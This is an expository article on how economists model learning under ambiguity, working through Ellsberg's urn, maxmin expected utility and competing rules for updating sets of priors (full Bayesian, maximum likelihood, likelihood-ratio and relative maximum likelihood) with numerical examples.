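# Learning under ambiguity in models of portfolio choice, asset prices and social learning

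## Ambiguity and the problem of learning from a set of probabilities

In economics and decision theory, ambiguity is uncertainty in which a person cannot settle on one probability distribution for what might happen. A roulette player can work out the odds from the wheel, but someone buying shares in a company with a new kind of product cannot, and neither can a visitor to a strange town who wonders whether the people queuing outside a restaurant are well informed. Economists often model such people as holding a set of probability distributions and choosing cautiously, taking all of them into account. They have used this approach to study how investors build portfolios, how markets price assets and how people learn by watching one another.

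Information keeps arriving in all of that work, so a model needs a rule for revising the set of probabilities as well as an account of caution. Economists have proposed several rules that give different results. An example with one urn of 90 balls shows how much two of them can differ.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable from unmeasurable uncertainty, but he thought that a person who had to bet on an urn of unknown contents would treat the chances as equal. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg described cases in which many people do not treat unknown chances as equal.

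In the best known of these, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red. The other sixty are black or yellow, and the bettor knows only that the number of black balls is between zero and sixty. The bettor will draw one ball at random, and there are four possible bets.

| Bet | Pays if red | Pays if black | Pays if yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
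| Red-or-yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black-or-yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Most people prefer a bet on Red to a bet on Black, and most prefer Black-or-yellow to Red-or-yellow. Each choice looks sensible by itself, but no single probability distribution fits both. If the bettor assigns probabilities r, b and y to the three colours, the first choice implies that r > b. The second implies that b + y > r + y, and so b > r. The bettor's attitude to risk can't explain the contradiction, because every bet has the same two prizes and anyone who maximises expected utility picks the one more likely to win.

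The choices also violate a postulate of Leonard Savage, the statistician whose 1954 axioms gave economists their standard argument for representing all uncertainty with probabilities. Under his "sure-thing principle", if two bets pay the same amount when some event happens, that amount should not affect the choice between them. The two pairs of bets differ only in what yellow pays, which is nothing on both bets in the Red and Black pair and $100 on both bets in the other pair.

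Ellsberg gathered his evidence informally, by putting the question to colleagues and letting them think it over. Some, including Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms or said they would. Others saw that their answers conflicted with the axioms, reflected on it and refused to change their answers. Ellsberg counted Savage himself in this group. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) report in their survey, *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, that experiments have since confirmed the typical pattern.

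### Maxmin expected utility

The bettor knows that a third of the balls are red. Let C be the set of all distributions consistent with this, which give red probability 1/3, black b and yellow 2/3 − b, for some b between 0 and 2/3. Each member of C is a prior, meaning a probability distribution that the bettor considers possible before seeing any data.

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a paper that reached its journal in 1989, proposed that a cautious person works out the expected utility of a bet under each prior in the set and takes the lowest figure as the value of the bet. She then chooses the bet with the highest value. For a bet f that pays f(s) when the state of the world is s, the value is

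V(f) = min over p in C of Σ p(s) · u(f(s)),

where u is the person's utility function and the sum runs over the states. This is maxmin expected utility. If $100 has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, the value of a bet on the urn is its lowest possible chance of winning. Red is worth 1/3, whatever b may be. Black is worth 0, because the urn may hold no black balls. Red-or-yellow is worth 1/3, since the worst case is now an urn with no yellow balls, and Black-or-yellow is worth 2/3. The bettor takes Red from the one pair and Black-or-yellow from the other, as most people do. She can do so because the worst case moves with the bet: she judges Black as if sixty balls were yellow, and Red-or-yellow as if none were.

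Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's choices follow the formula if and only if those choices satisfy a short list of conditions, most of them standard. One of the less standard conditions is a liking for hedges, meaning that a person who is indifferent between two bets finds a mixture of them at least as good. In the urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0, but tossing a coin to choose between them gives a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the mix of colours. The other is a weakened form of the usual independence axiom, which requires only that a preference between two bets survives when the person mixes both, in the same proportion, with the same constant prize.

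In reply to critics who find the formula paranoid, Epstein and Schneider (2010), in *Ambiguity and Asset Markets*, argue that a person's set need not include every logically possible distribution. For example, a bettor who believes there are between 15 and 45 black balls values Black at 1/6 and Red-or-yellow at 1/2, and still makes the usual choices.

Ellsberg's own rule was milder. He took a weighted average of expected utility under a person's best guess and expected utility in the worst case, with more weight on the best guess the more confident the person felt. Suppose the best guess is that all three colours are equally likely and it gets a weight of 1/4. Black is then worth 1/12 and Red-or-yellow 5/12. If the bettor sees a small sample from the urn and the weight rises to 3/4, the values become 1/4 and 7/12, closer to the 1/3 and 2/3 that the best guess alone would give. Ellsberg thus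 allowed for learning, and he remarked that the set of reasonable distributions would shrink as observations came in, but he did not work out which distributions to drop.

### One prior, and then many

For a person with a single prior, the rule for learning is Bayes' rule. On finding out that an event E has happened, she replaces her probability p(A) for any event A with

p(A | E) = p(A and E) / p(E).

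She drops the states that E excludes and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add to one. A bettor who gave each colour a probability of 1/3 and then learns that the ball is not yellow moves to (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2 for red.

Bayes' rule also applies when someone is unsure what the urn contains, provided she can put weights on the possibilities. Suppose she thinks that the sixty unknown balls are either all yellow or all black, and that these are equally likely. The probability of "not yellow" was 1/3 in the urn without black balls and 1 in the urn without yellow balls, so learning that the ball is not yellow shifts her weights from one-to-one to one-to-three. Red is now certain if the urn has no black balls and has a probability of 1/3 if it has no yellow ones, so her overall probability of red is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. The update revises the probability of red within each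 urn and also shifts weight towards the urn in which "not yellow" was more likely.

A person who holds a set of priors without weights can still apply Bayes' rule to each one, but she has no weights to shift toward the priors that better fit the evidence. She needs some other ground for deciding whether to keep a prior that made the evidence unlikely. (Smooth ambiguity models, a rival to maxmin, avoid this problem by keeping the weights and adding a separate dislike of not knowing which distribution is true.) Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, observes that the updating question has no single answer outside Savage's framework. Cheng (2021), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, splits updating into two steps: discard the priors that the evidence has made implausible, then apply Bayes' rule to the rest. The two most popular rules handle the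 first step in opposite ways.

Under full Bayesian updating, also called prior-by-prior updating, the person applies Bayes' rule to every prior in C that gave the event a positive probability. Under maximum likelihood updating, which *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) defined for sets of priors, she applies Bayes' rule only to the priors in C that gave the event the highest probability. In both cases she then chooses by maxmin expected utility, using the revised set.

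### Learning that the ball is not yellow

Suppose a referee draws the ball and tells the bettor only that it is not yellow. Under a prior that gives black probability b, this news has probability 1/3 + b, so Bayes' rule updates the probability of red from 1/3 to (1/3) / (1/3 + b).

| Black balls in the urn | Probability of "not yellow" | Chance of red after the news | Chance of black after the news |
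|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 30 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 60 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

A full Bayesian bettor keeps all the rows and the cases between them. She knew the chance of red exactly before the news, but now it could be anywhere from 1/3 to 1. A maximum likelihood bettor keeps only the last row, the urn with no yellow balls, and concludes that the chance of red is exactly 1/3 and that of black 2/3.

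Each of them now chooses between a bet on red and a bet on black. The full Bayesian values red at 1/3 and black at 0, and bets on red. The maximum likelihood bettor values red at 1/3 and black at 2/3, and bets on black, even though both started with the same priors and heard the same news.

Both updating rules look a little odd. The full Bayesian avoids betting on black because the urn may contain no black balls. She gives this possibility as much influence as before, even though it made the news only a third as likely as the urn with the most black balls did. Pires concedes that this can be called extreme, but argues that a conservative person would not reject a distribution unless sure that it was false. The maximum likelihood bettor may err in the opposite direction. She discards an urn with 59 black balls and one yellow, although it gave the news a probability of 89/90, and after one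 draw she acts as if she knew that all 60 balls that are not red are black.

The choice of rule matters only when the priors assign different probabilities to the evidence. If the referee had announced "not red", the news would have had probability 2/3 under every prior. The evidence would then have given neither bettor a reason to prefer one prior to another, so both would have kept the whole set, with the chance of black anywhere from 0 to 1.

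A bettor who learns something about the draw may also be unable to follow the plan that was best beforehand. Machina and Siniscalchi work through a case in which the bettor may either leave before the draw with an even chance of $100 or stay. If she stays and the ball is yellow, she gets $100. If it is not yellow, she is told so and chooses red or black. Before the draw, staying and then choosing black is the Black-or-yellow bet, worth 2/3, while staying and then choosing red is Red-or-yellow, worth 1/3. Leaving is worth 1/2, so the best plan is to stay and choose black. But a full Bayesian knows that she will want red once she hears "not yellow". Staying is therefore worth only 1/3 to her, and she leaves. The maximum likelihood bettor stays and, if the ball is not yellow, chooses black as planned.

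Now suppose that the bettor has to stay and that yellow pays nothing. The plans are now the plain Red bet, worth 1/3, and the plain Black bet, worth 0. Both bettors plan on red. The full Bayesian sticks to it, but the maximum likelihood bettor switches to black when she learns that the ball is not yellow. Each bettor therefore violates dynamic consistency in one of the two cases, because she does not carry out the plan that looked best at the start. No other rule of this kind is dynamically consistent in both cases. Once the bettor knows that the ball is not yellow, the yellow prize is irrelevant and the two cases present the same choice. The usual Ellsberg preferences lead her to plan differently in the two cases, so if she then chooses the same color in both, she must abandon one of her plans.

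Many applied models of contract design and persuasion under ambiguity simply assume full Bayesian updating, and Cheng warns that their conclusions may depend on it. In one published example, a sender does better with deliberately ambiguous messages than with any unambiguous ones. Cheng shows that this scheme does worse than the best unambiguous one if the receiver leans even slightly towards maximum likelihood. Cheng then constructs another ambiguous scheme in which each message has the same probability under every possible version. The receiver therefore has no reason to discard any version as less likely, as with "not red" in the urn, and the sender still gains.

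The same issue arises in models of portfolio choice, asset prices and social learning. Suppose an investor does not know the average return on shares and judges them by the lowest average she thinks possible. Whether she buys after several good years depends on whether her set still includes the low averages that made those years unlikely. Traders who receive news of unknown reliability can price it using every degree of reliability they consider possible, or only the one that best explains the news, and the price will move by a different amount. Similarly, a person who watches others choose may not know how well informed they were. If she keeps every possibility open, the crowd may know nothing or far more than she does, and which of these is the worst case depends on the action she is considering. Keeping only the likeliest account of what the crowd knows may lead her to follow or ignore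 it with a confidence that the evidence hardly supports.

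## Full Bayesian updating: keep every prior

Suppose the bettor thinks the urn holds between 15 and 45 black balls, and it actually holds 15. The referee will then announce "not yellow" after half of all draws. Each time, a maximum likelihood bettor keeps only the urn with 45 black balls and throws out the true one, even though an event that happens half the time, or even a tenth of the time, is weak evidence against a distribution. A full Bayesian updates every distribution in her set, so if the true one is there at the start, its update stays in the set whatever she hears. Because she values each bet by its worst case, she then never values one at more than its true expected utility given the news.

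### Pires's axiom

Pires gave the rule a foundation in choices. Take a bet f, an event E and a constant prize y. Suppose that a person who has learned that E happened would be indifferent between f and y. Then before any news, the axiom requires, she should be indifferent between y and a package that gives her f if E happens and y if it does not. In symbols,

if f ~_E y, then (f on E, y off E) ~ y,

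where ~ is indifference before the news and ~_E is indifference once she knows E. The package gives her something worth y in either case. Anyone with a single prior who uses Bayes' rule satisfies the axiom automatically.

In the urn with 15 to 45 black balls, a full Bayesian who hears "not yellow" values a bet on black at 1/3. Before the news, she also assigns a value of 1/3 to a bet that pays 1 on black, 0 on red and 1/3 on yellow, since that is its expected payoff in the worst case of 15 black balls. The two values match, as the axiom requires. A maximum likelihood bettor values the bet on black at 3/5 after the news. Before the news, she values a bet that pays 1 on black, 0 on red and 3/5 on yellow at only 7/15, so she violates the axiom.

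To see why the axiom yields the rule, write the value of the package under one prior p as

p(E) · E_p[u(f) | E] + (1 − p(E)) · u(y).

A full Bayesian sets u(y) equal to the lowest of the conditional expectations E_p[u(f) | E]. The package's expected utility is then at least u(y) under every prior and exactly u(y) under the prior with the lowest conditional expectation, so she is indifferent. If she discards one of the updated priors, some bet f has a lower expected utility under the discarded distribution than under all those she kept, so she values f too highly after the news. The prior that produced that distribution was in her set before the news, and under it the package's expected utility is below u(y). If she instead adds a distribution that no prior produces, she undervalues some bet after the news, and the package is worth more than u(y). Only the full set of updated priors makes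 her indifferent for every bet. The proof needs every prior to give E a positive probability. Otherwise the axiom guarantees only that the new set contains all the updated priors, and it may contain others.

### A plan abandoned after the news

The axiom links bets with constant prizes but does not cover choices between two uncertain bets, where a full Bayesian can change her mind. Take the two-stage bet in which yellow wins $100 and, if the ball is not yellow, she is told so and bets on red or black. With 15 to 45 black balls, planning on black is worth 2/3 and planning on red 1/2, so she plans on black. After learning that the ball is not yellow, she values red at 2/5 and black at 1/3, and bets on red. Her ranking changes because all sixty balls of uncertain colour won under the plan to bet on black, so their mix did not matter beforehand, but the values of both bets depend on it once yellow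 is ruled out.

Faro and Lefort's *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) attributes such reversals to "forced choices". If every prior ranks one bet above another, and the two pay the same when E does not happen, then every updated prior ranks them the same way, so the news cannot reverse the ranking. Reversals occur only where the priors disagree and the person has to choose anyway. That is a fair defence of her beliefs, but she still ends up with a plan that she valued at 1/2 when she could have had one worth 2/3.

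### Rectangular sets

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, a paper published the following year, kept the rule and changed the set. News arrives in steps, and at each point the person has a one-step-ahead set, which holds the probabilities she considers possible for the next piece of news. Her set of priors is rectangular if it contains every distribution that she could assemble by picking any member of the one-step-ahead set at each point, independently of her picks elsewhere. With a single piece of news, E or not E, the set must contain

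m(E) · p(· | E) + m(not E) · p′(· | not E)

for all m, p and p′ in it, even if these are three different priors.

Epstein and Schneider proved that, given some standard conditions, a person who uses maxmin after every piece of news is dynamically consistent if and only if her set is rectangular and she updates it prior by prior. So the theorem also supports full Bayesian updating, since no other rule gives consistent maxmin choices of this kind. It makes models easier to solve as well. If c_t is consumption at time t and β the discount factor, the value of a plan is

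V_t = u(c_t) + β · min E_m[V_{t+1}],

where the minimum runs over the one-step-ahead set, and a modeller can work backwards from the last period.

In the urn example, which Epstein and Schneider analyse with other colours, the rectangular set includes priors that the bettor knows are wrong. The probability of "not yellow" ranges from 1/2 to 5/6, and the probability of red after that news ranges from 2/5 to 2/3. In the original set, the second probability falls as the first rises, because more black balls make "not yellow" more likely and red, after that news, less likely. The rectangular set allows every combination. Pairing 5/6 with 2/3 gives red a probability of 5/9, as if the urn held 50 red balls, although the bettor knows that it holds 30.

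| Bet | Value with the original set | Value with the rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Black | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Red-or-yellow | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Black-or-yellow | 2/3 | 4/9 |

The extra priors lower the value of only the two bets whose chances she knew. In the two-stage bet, she now plans from the start to bet on red and follows that plan. She is therefore consistent, but she no longer makes the usual Ellsberg choice.

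Epstein and Schneider concede that dynamic consistency is problematic in this example, but they think it is natural in macroeconomics and finance, where people's beliefs usually concern the next step. They also separate the probability laws that a person thinks possible from the priors in the formula, which also reflect her reasoning backwards from the end, so nobody has to believe that there are 50 red balls. But she still turns down a bet that she knows will win two times in three. Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which news arrives. If the referee were going to announce whether the ball is red, the original set would need no additions.

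### News that widens the range

In the urn, "not yellow" turned an exact chance of red into a range, but "yellow" would have settled the matter. Sometimes every possible message widens the range, and theorists call this dilation. Suppose that someone tosses a fair coin out of the bettor's sight and a witness reports "heads" or "tails". The report is right with probability q, whichever way the coin landed, and the bettor knows only that q lies between 1/4 and 3/4. After "heads", Bayes' rule gives heads a probability of

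(q/2) / (q/2 + (1 − q)/2) = q,

and after "tails" it gives 1 − q. Either way, a chance that was exactly 1/2 now lies anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4. A ticket that wins on heads falls in value from 1/2 to 1/4 whatever the witness says. The bettor would then sell it for a sure prize worth 0.4, although before the report she would have refused, and she would pay not to hear the report at all.

The wider range is easier to defend than the sale, because she does not know what the report means. It is odd, though, that she cannot ignore a report she does not trust. Maximum likelihood updating would not help, because every value of q gives the report "heads" the same probability of 1/2, so she would have no reason to drop any. A rectangular set makes her consistent, but only by pairing one value of q with "heads" and another with "tails". Before any report, she therefore puts the chance of heads between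 1/4 and 3/4, even though she knows the coin is fair.

### When to stop gathering information

*Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2024) studies how much people choose to learn before they act. The decision maker updates each prior separately, and the set of priors is not enlarged. She must choose between two irreversible actions, each right in one of two states, and may first pay to search for proof, which can arrive in only one of the states.

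Think of a chief executive deciding whether to launch a drug. The right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Testing costs 0.2 a year, and if the drug works, proof arrives at an average rate of one a year. With a single prior, she would test until the probability that the drug works fell to 0.2 and then abandon it. Suppose instead that her priors run from 0.6 to 0.8. At the start she worries about paying for years of tests on a useless drug, so 0.6 is the worst case, and the best plan is to test for about 1.8 years and then give up. If no proof has come by then, her range is 0.2 to 0.4. Now she worries about abandoning a drug that works. The worst case has moved to 0.4, which calls for another year of tests, and she carries on. (Under maximum likelihood updating she would have dropped every prior but 0.6 after the first moment without proof.)

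A person who foresees this may act early to prevent it. Auster and colleagues show that if her range of priors is wide enough, she gives up at random during a stretch before the worst case switches. Stopping at random hedges her by making her expected payoff the same in both states. If she gets through the stretch, she searches for longer than someone with a single prior would. The hedge works only if she thinks of the worst case as fixed before she randomises. Without randomisation, and with symmetric payoffs and a wide enough range, she stops at one particular point but would have kept searching just before or just after it. As support, Auster and colleagues cite a survey by Barkley-Levenson and Fox (2016) in which indecisive people also tended to be impulsive, a finding that fits the model but also fits many other explanations. Dilation does not arise here, since proof is always good news.

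Epstein and Ji (2022), in *Optimal Learning Under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, also update prior by prior, but they use the enlarged set, which keeps plans consistent. In one of their models, a person can bet on an urn that is half red or on a second urn whose share of red balls is either 3/8 or 5/8. Before betting, she can pay to watch a noisy signal of which share it is. In their numerical example, she watches for a while if the chance that the second urn leans towards red lies between 0.48 and 0.52. If it lies between 0.475 and 0.525, she bets on the first urn at once without watching. When the signal has pointed to red, she predicts what comes next with the prior most favourable to blue, and when it has pointed to blue, with the prior most favourable to red. She therefore expects the evidence to keep cancelling out and learning to be slow. If she does watch, she watches longer the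 wider her range, and she never bets on the first urn afterwards.

Epstein and Ji suggest that this could explain an experiment by Trautmann and Zeckhauser in which some subjects passed up free chances to learn about an ambiguous urn. They also object to the other approach because they see no reason to recommend a criterion that produces inconsistent plans and then tell people to play strategically against their future selves. This is persuasive as advice, but Auster and colleagues are describing behaviour, and people do give up projects suddenly or continue them for too long. In both models, when signals arrive gradually, it can be best to stop even though continuing would be best under each prior in the set taken alone. Random early stopping appears only in the model without the enlarged set. Both papers use the same updating rule, so the difference comes from the set.

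### Letting the plan decide which priors to keep

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, point out that no model in which people reason backwards from the end can reproduce the usual Ellsberg choices both when yellow pays $100 and when it pays nothing. They instead let the decision maker's update depend on her original plan and on the other options she had. She applies Bayes' rule only to some of her priors, chosen so that the original plan still looks best.

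In the urn with 15 to 45 black balls, if yellow pays $100 and she planned on black, the most cautious rule of this kind keeps the urns with at least 30 black balls. If yellow pays nothing and she planned on red, it keeps those with at most 30. She sticks to her plan both times. If a third option pays a sure prize worth 0.55 whenever the ball is not yellow, her plans do not change. But to stick to them, she must believe that red has a chance of at least 0.55 when yellow pays nothing and at most 0.45 when yellow pays $100, even though she has received the same news about the same urn.

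Hanany and Klibanoff accept that an earlier choice may shape a later one, and they show that several stronger versions of dynamic consistency are impossible for maxmin preferences. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2009) extends the approach to ambiguity-averse preferences in general, and *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) provides algorithms for it. The rule works well as a way of keeping to a plan, but it is less convincing as an account of what someone has learned, because the prize on a colour that has been ruled out is not evidence about the urn.

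### When the data change nothing

The most serious objection to keeping every prior is that a person may learn nothing from repeated observations. In an example from *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, a quantity rises or falls by one at each step, and the person's one-step-ahead set is the same after every history. If that set puts the chance of a rise between 0.4 and 0.6, her range for the next step is still 0.4 to 0.6 after a thousand rises in a row. Her set of priors includes processes that use one chance for the first thousand steps and a different one for the next, so the past rises don't narrow her range.

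That may be reasonable if each step is a separate experiment. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *IID*, distinguish identical experiments from those that a person merely cannot tell apart, and they count their model's ability to express the difference as a strength. But the problem can also arise with a thousand tosses of one coin. If each prior puts probability one on a single bias, with the biases running from 0.4 to 0.6, Bayes' rule cannot change any of them. After a thousand heads the person still keeps the bias of 0.4, although the data were about 10^176 times less likely under it than under 0.6. The chief executive has the same trouble if her priors run from 0 to 1. Years without proof leave her range unchanged, and with the payoffs above she gives up at a constant rate of about 0.45 a year however long she has searched. Hill (2019), in *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, identifies updating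 from complete ignorance as a problem for both full Bayesian and maximum likelihood updating.

Full Bayesian updating allows learning when each prior spreads its weight over several possible biases, as the executive's did when her range fell from 0.6–0.8 to 0.2–0.4. Epstein and Schneider also let the one-step-ahead set depend on history, but their theorem does not determine how it should. Another option is to drop any prior whose likelihood falls too far below the highest. This would eliminate the 0.4 coin after a few dozen heads, but it would not help with the quantity that rises and falls, because a process can fit the first thousand steps perfectly and still assign any chance in the range to the next.

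## Likelihood-based updating: discard priors that fit the data badly

Suppose a person thinks that a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, and then sees ten heads in a row. The run was about 58 times more likely under 60%, but under full Bayesian updating she keeps both figures. Under a likelihood-based rule, she compares how probable the data were under each prior and discards the priors that fit badly.

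### Maximum likelihood and the best prize

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived maximum likelihood updating from preferences over bets. If someone obeys Savage's sure-thing principle, we can find how she would rank two bets after learning that E happened by making both pay the same prize h if E does not happen and asking which she prefers now. Any h gives the same answer. For a maxmin bettor the answer depends on h, so Gilboa and Schmeidler had to choose one. They chose the best prize available, which they considered suitably pessimistic. As Pires explains it, the bettor assumes that she would have won the best prize if E had not happened, so her ranking reflects disappointment that it did.

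In the urn of 90 balls, putting the best prize on yellow turns a bet on black into Black-or-yellow, worth 2/3, and a bet on red into Red-or-yellow, worth 1/3. These are also the values that a maximum likelihood bettor gives the two bets after hearing "not yellow". To see why, write the value of the enlarged bet under a prior p as

p(E) · E_p[u(f) | E] + (1 − p(E)) · u(h).

If h is much better than anything f pays, the worst-case prior makes E as likely as possible, so the bettor judges f by the priors with the highest p(E).

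Gilboa and Schmeidler also studied a model in which a person attaches a number v to each event, and the numbers need not add up as probabilities do. In the urn, v could be the lowest chance of winning: 0 for black, 0 for yellow and 2/3 for black-or-yellow. In that model, the best-prize choice leads to a formula that statisticians call the Dempster–Shafer rule:

v(A | E) = [v(A or not E) − v(not E)] / [1 − v(not E)].

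Once the ball is known not to be yellow, the formula gives black a weight of (2/3 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 2/3. The formula agrees with maximum likelihood updating whenever both models represent the same person's preferences.

Many sets of priors are not based on such numbers, and the best prize may then be too small for the best-prize condition to hold. Cheng gives an example with three states and three priors. One prior gives each state probability 1/3. The other two give state 3 probability 1/2 and the remaining 1/2 to either state 1 or state 2. On learning that state 3 did not occur, a maximum likelihood updater keeps only the even prior, so a bet that pays 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2 is worth 1/2 to her. If prizes run from 0 to 1, the condition requires that, before the news, she be indifferent between two packages that both pay 1 in state 3, where one gives her the bet in the other states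 and the other gives her a sure 1/2. But she values the first package at 1/2 and the second at 2/3, because the worst prior is different for each. The prize in state 3 would have to be at least 2 for the condition to hold, or 4 if the bet paid 2 in state 1.

Cheng therefore replaces the best prize with a sufficiently good one, whose size depends on the bet and the event E. A person with maxmin preferences follows maximum likelihood updating if and only if her choices satisfy this amended condition. It is the first axiom for the rule that covers maxmin preferences in general. It differs from Pires's axiom for full Bayesian updating only in the prize she gets when E does not happen. Pires sets that prize at the bet's value after the news, while Cheng sets it very high.

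Neither axiom depends on how well a prior predicted the news. Someone can drop the 40% coin after ten heads without being disappointed. The pessimism is also odd, because it leaves a person less cautious. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2021) shows that the more priors she discards for fitting the news badly, the less ambiguity averse she is afterwards, so maximum likelihood updating makes her less cautious than any milder version of the rule. The statistical argument for dropping priors is more convincing, and it does not require her to keep only the priors that fit best.

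### A threshold for the likelihood

Under likelihood-ratio updating, the person chooses a threshold α between 0 and 1 and keeps every prior that gave the news at least α times the highest probability that any prior gave it. Her revised set is

{ p(· | E) : p in C and p(E) ≥ α · max over q in C of q(E) }.

With α = 0 she keeps every prior, and with α = 1 she is a maximum likelihood updater. Statisticians call the same test "soft revision", and *Semi-Supervised Learning guided by the Generalized Bayes Rule under Soft Revision* (2024) uses it to narrow a set of priors when an algorithm chooses which of its own predicted labels to add to its training data. In the urn of 90 balls, α = 0 and α = 1 lead to opposite bets after "not yellow", and a likelihood-ratio updater switches from red to black as α rises past 1/2. At α = 1/2 she keeps the urns with at least 15 black balls and values both bets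 at 1/3.

Kovach derives the rule from two conditions on choices. First, if a person prefers, before the news, an option that gives her f if E happens and x otherwise to a sure x, she must prefer f to x once she knows that E happened. Second, if she keeps a prior, she must also keep every prior that made E more likely. Kovach's version lets the threshold vary with the event, since a person may be reluctant to judge her priors by news from a source she does not trust.

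Kovach illustrates how the threshold works with an example. A bettor has three priors for a draw from an urn of red, blue and yellow balls, and she learns that the drawn ball is not yellow.

| Prior | Red | Blue | Yellow | Probability of "not yellow" | Ratio to the highest | Chance of red after the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
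| C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

With α = 0.5 she drops C, and the chance of red runs from 0.50 to 0.75 if she tests only these three priors. Before the news, a maxmin bettor makes the same choices if her set also contains all the mixtures of A, B and C, because the worst case is always one of the three. The mixtures do matter after the test. A mixture of nine parts C to one part A gives "not yellow" a probability of 0.45, which just passes, and puts the chance of red at 0.30. Kovach applies the test to the mixtures too, so C is dropped but mixtures containing it still lower the bottom of the range.

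### Contracting the set

Cheng proposes a different compromise, relative maximum likelihood updating. The person does not test her priors one at a time, but shrinks the whole set towards its best-fitting members. If C*(E) is the set of priors that gave E the highest probability, she applies Bayes' rule to

C_α(E) = { α · p + (1 − α) · q : p in C*(E), q in C }.

Here too α = 0 gives full Bayesian updating and α = 1 gives maximum likelihood, but the values in between have a different meaning. The table shows the range of probabilities of red under each rule.

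| α | Likelihood ratio, three priors only | Likelihood ratio, with mixtures | Relative maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25–0.75 (A, B, C) | 0.25–0.75 | 0.25–0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.50–0.75 (A, B) | 0.30–0.75 | 0.42–0.62 |
| 0.75 | 0.50–0.75 (A, B) | 0.43–0.75 | 0.47–0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 (A) | 0.48–0.72 | 0.49–0.52 |
| 1 | 0.50 (A) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At either extreme the bettor is indifferent between a bet on red and a bet on blue, because the range is symmetric around one half. Under Cheng's rule she strictly prefers red at every value in between. A likelihood-ratio updater who also tests the mixtures is indifferent until α exceeds C's ratio of 0.44, then strictly prefers red for any higher α below 1. A result that holds under both extreme rules therefore may not hold between them.

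Cheng's rule also breaks Kovach's second condition. At α = 0.5 the bettor drops B, which gave the news a probability of 0.8, but keeps an equal mixture of A and C, which gave it only 0.65. Cheng's axioms relax the two that characterise the extreme rules. If the bettor values f at y after the news, then before the news she may value a bet that pays f on E and y otherwise at less than y. She may also prefer a bet that pays f on E and a very good prize otherwise to one that pays y on E and the same prize otherwise. A further condition makes the contraction linear.

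The two rules differ more seriously in how they treat weak evidence. Suppose the witness, who reports a coin toss correctly with a probability between 1/4 and 3/4, reports "heads" for a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. That report had a probability of 0.505 if the witness is at her most reliable and 0.495 if she is at her least. A bettor who uses the likelihood-ratio rule with a threshold of 0.5 discards nothing and values a ticket that wins on heads at 0.26. A bettor who uses relative maximum likelihood with α = 0.5 drops every reliability below one half and values the ticket at 0.51. If the coin were exactly fair, the same bettor would drop nothing and value the ticket at 0.25. The jump from 0.25 to 0.51 is hard to defend as a response to evidence. But relative maximum likelihood does cure the inertia of the coin example. With α = 0.5, every prior the bettor keeps after ten heads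 puts a weight of at least 0.98 on the 60% coin, because each one started with some weight on it.

### Testing theories about a whole history

A person who discards priors after each piece of news can end up with beliefs that depend on the order of the news. Suppose α is 0.1 and the two coins again have a 40% and a 60% chance of heads. After six heads, the 40% coin has a likelihood ratio of 0.088, so she drops it. If six tails follow, the twelve tosses favour neither coin, but she is still sure she has the 60% coin. Kovach calls this a primacy effect and shows that only full Bayesian updating is certain to avoid it.

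*Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) avoids this problem by repeating the test on the whole history after every observation, so that a discarded explanation can return. The model also separates what a person can learn from what she cannot. In one example, a person draws a ball from a different urn each period. Every urn holds five balls, one of which is a "coin ball". A single fair coin toss sets its colour, black or white, for all the urns. A new administrator chooses the other four balls each time, with no knowledge of earlier urns, and must include at least one of each colour. The person can learn the colour of the coin ball, but she has no basis for learning how future administrators will choose.

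The model has four ingredients:

- Θ, the possible values of a fixed parameter θ (here, the colour of the coin ball);
- M₀, a set of priors over θ (here, just the 50–50 prior);
- L, a set of likelihoods, each of which gives the probability of every observation for every value of θ, and any of which may apply in any period (here, one for each mix of the other four balls that she thinks possible);
- α, the threshold, which is greater than 0 and at most 1.

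A theory of the data is a prior μ₀ from M₀ together with a sequence of likelihoods ℓ₁, …, ℓ_t, one for each period so far. The probability that it gives the observations s₁, …, s_t is

D(μ₀, ℓ₁, …, ℓ_t) = ∫ ℓ₁(s₁ | θ) · … · ℓ_t(s_t | θ) dμ₀(θ).

The person updates μ₀ by Bayes' rule under each theory that passes the test, and the surviving set of beliefs about θ is

M_t = { μ_t(· ; μ₀, ℓ₁, …, ℓ_t) : D(μ₀, ℓ₁, …, ℓ_t) ≥ α · max D },

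where the maximum runs over all theories. To predict the next observation, she combines every surviving belief with every likelihood in L:

P_t = { ∫ ℓ(· | θ) dμ(θ) : μ in M_t, ℓ in L }.

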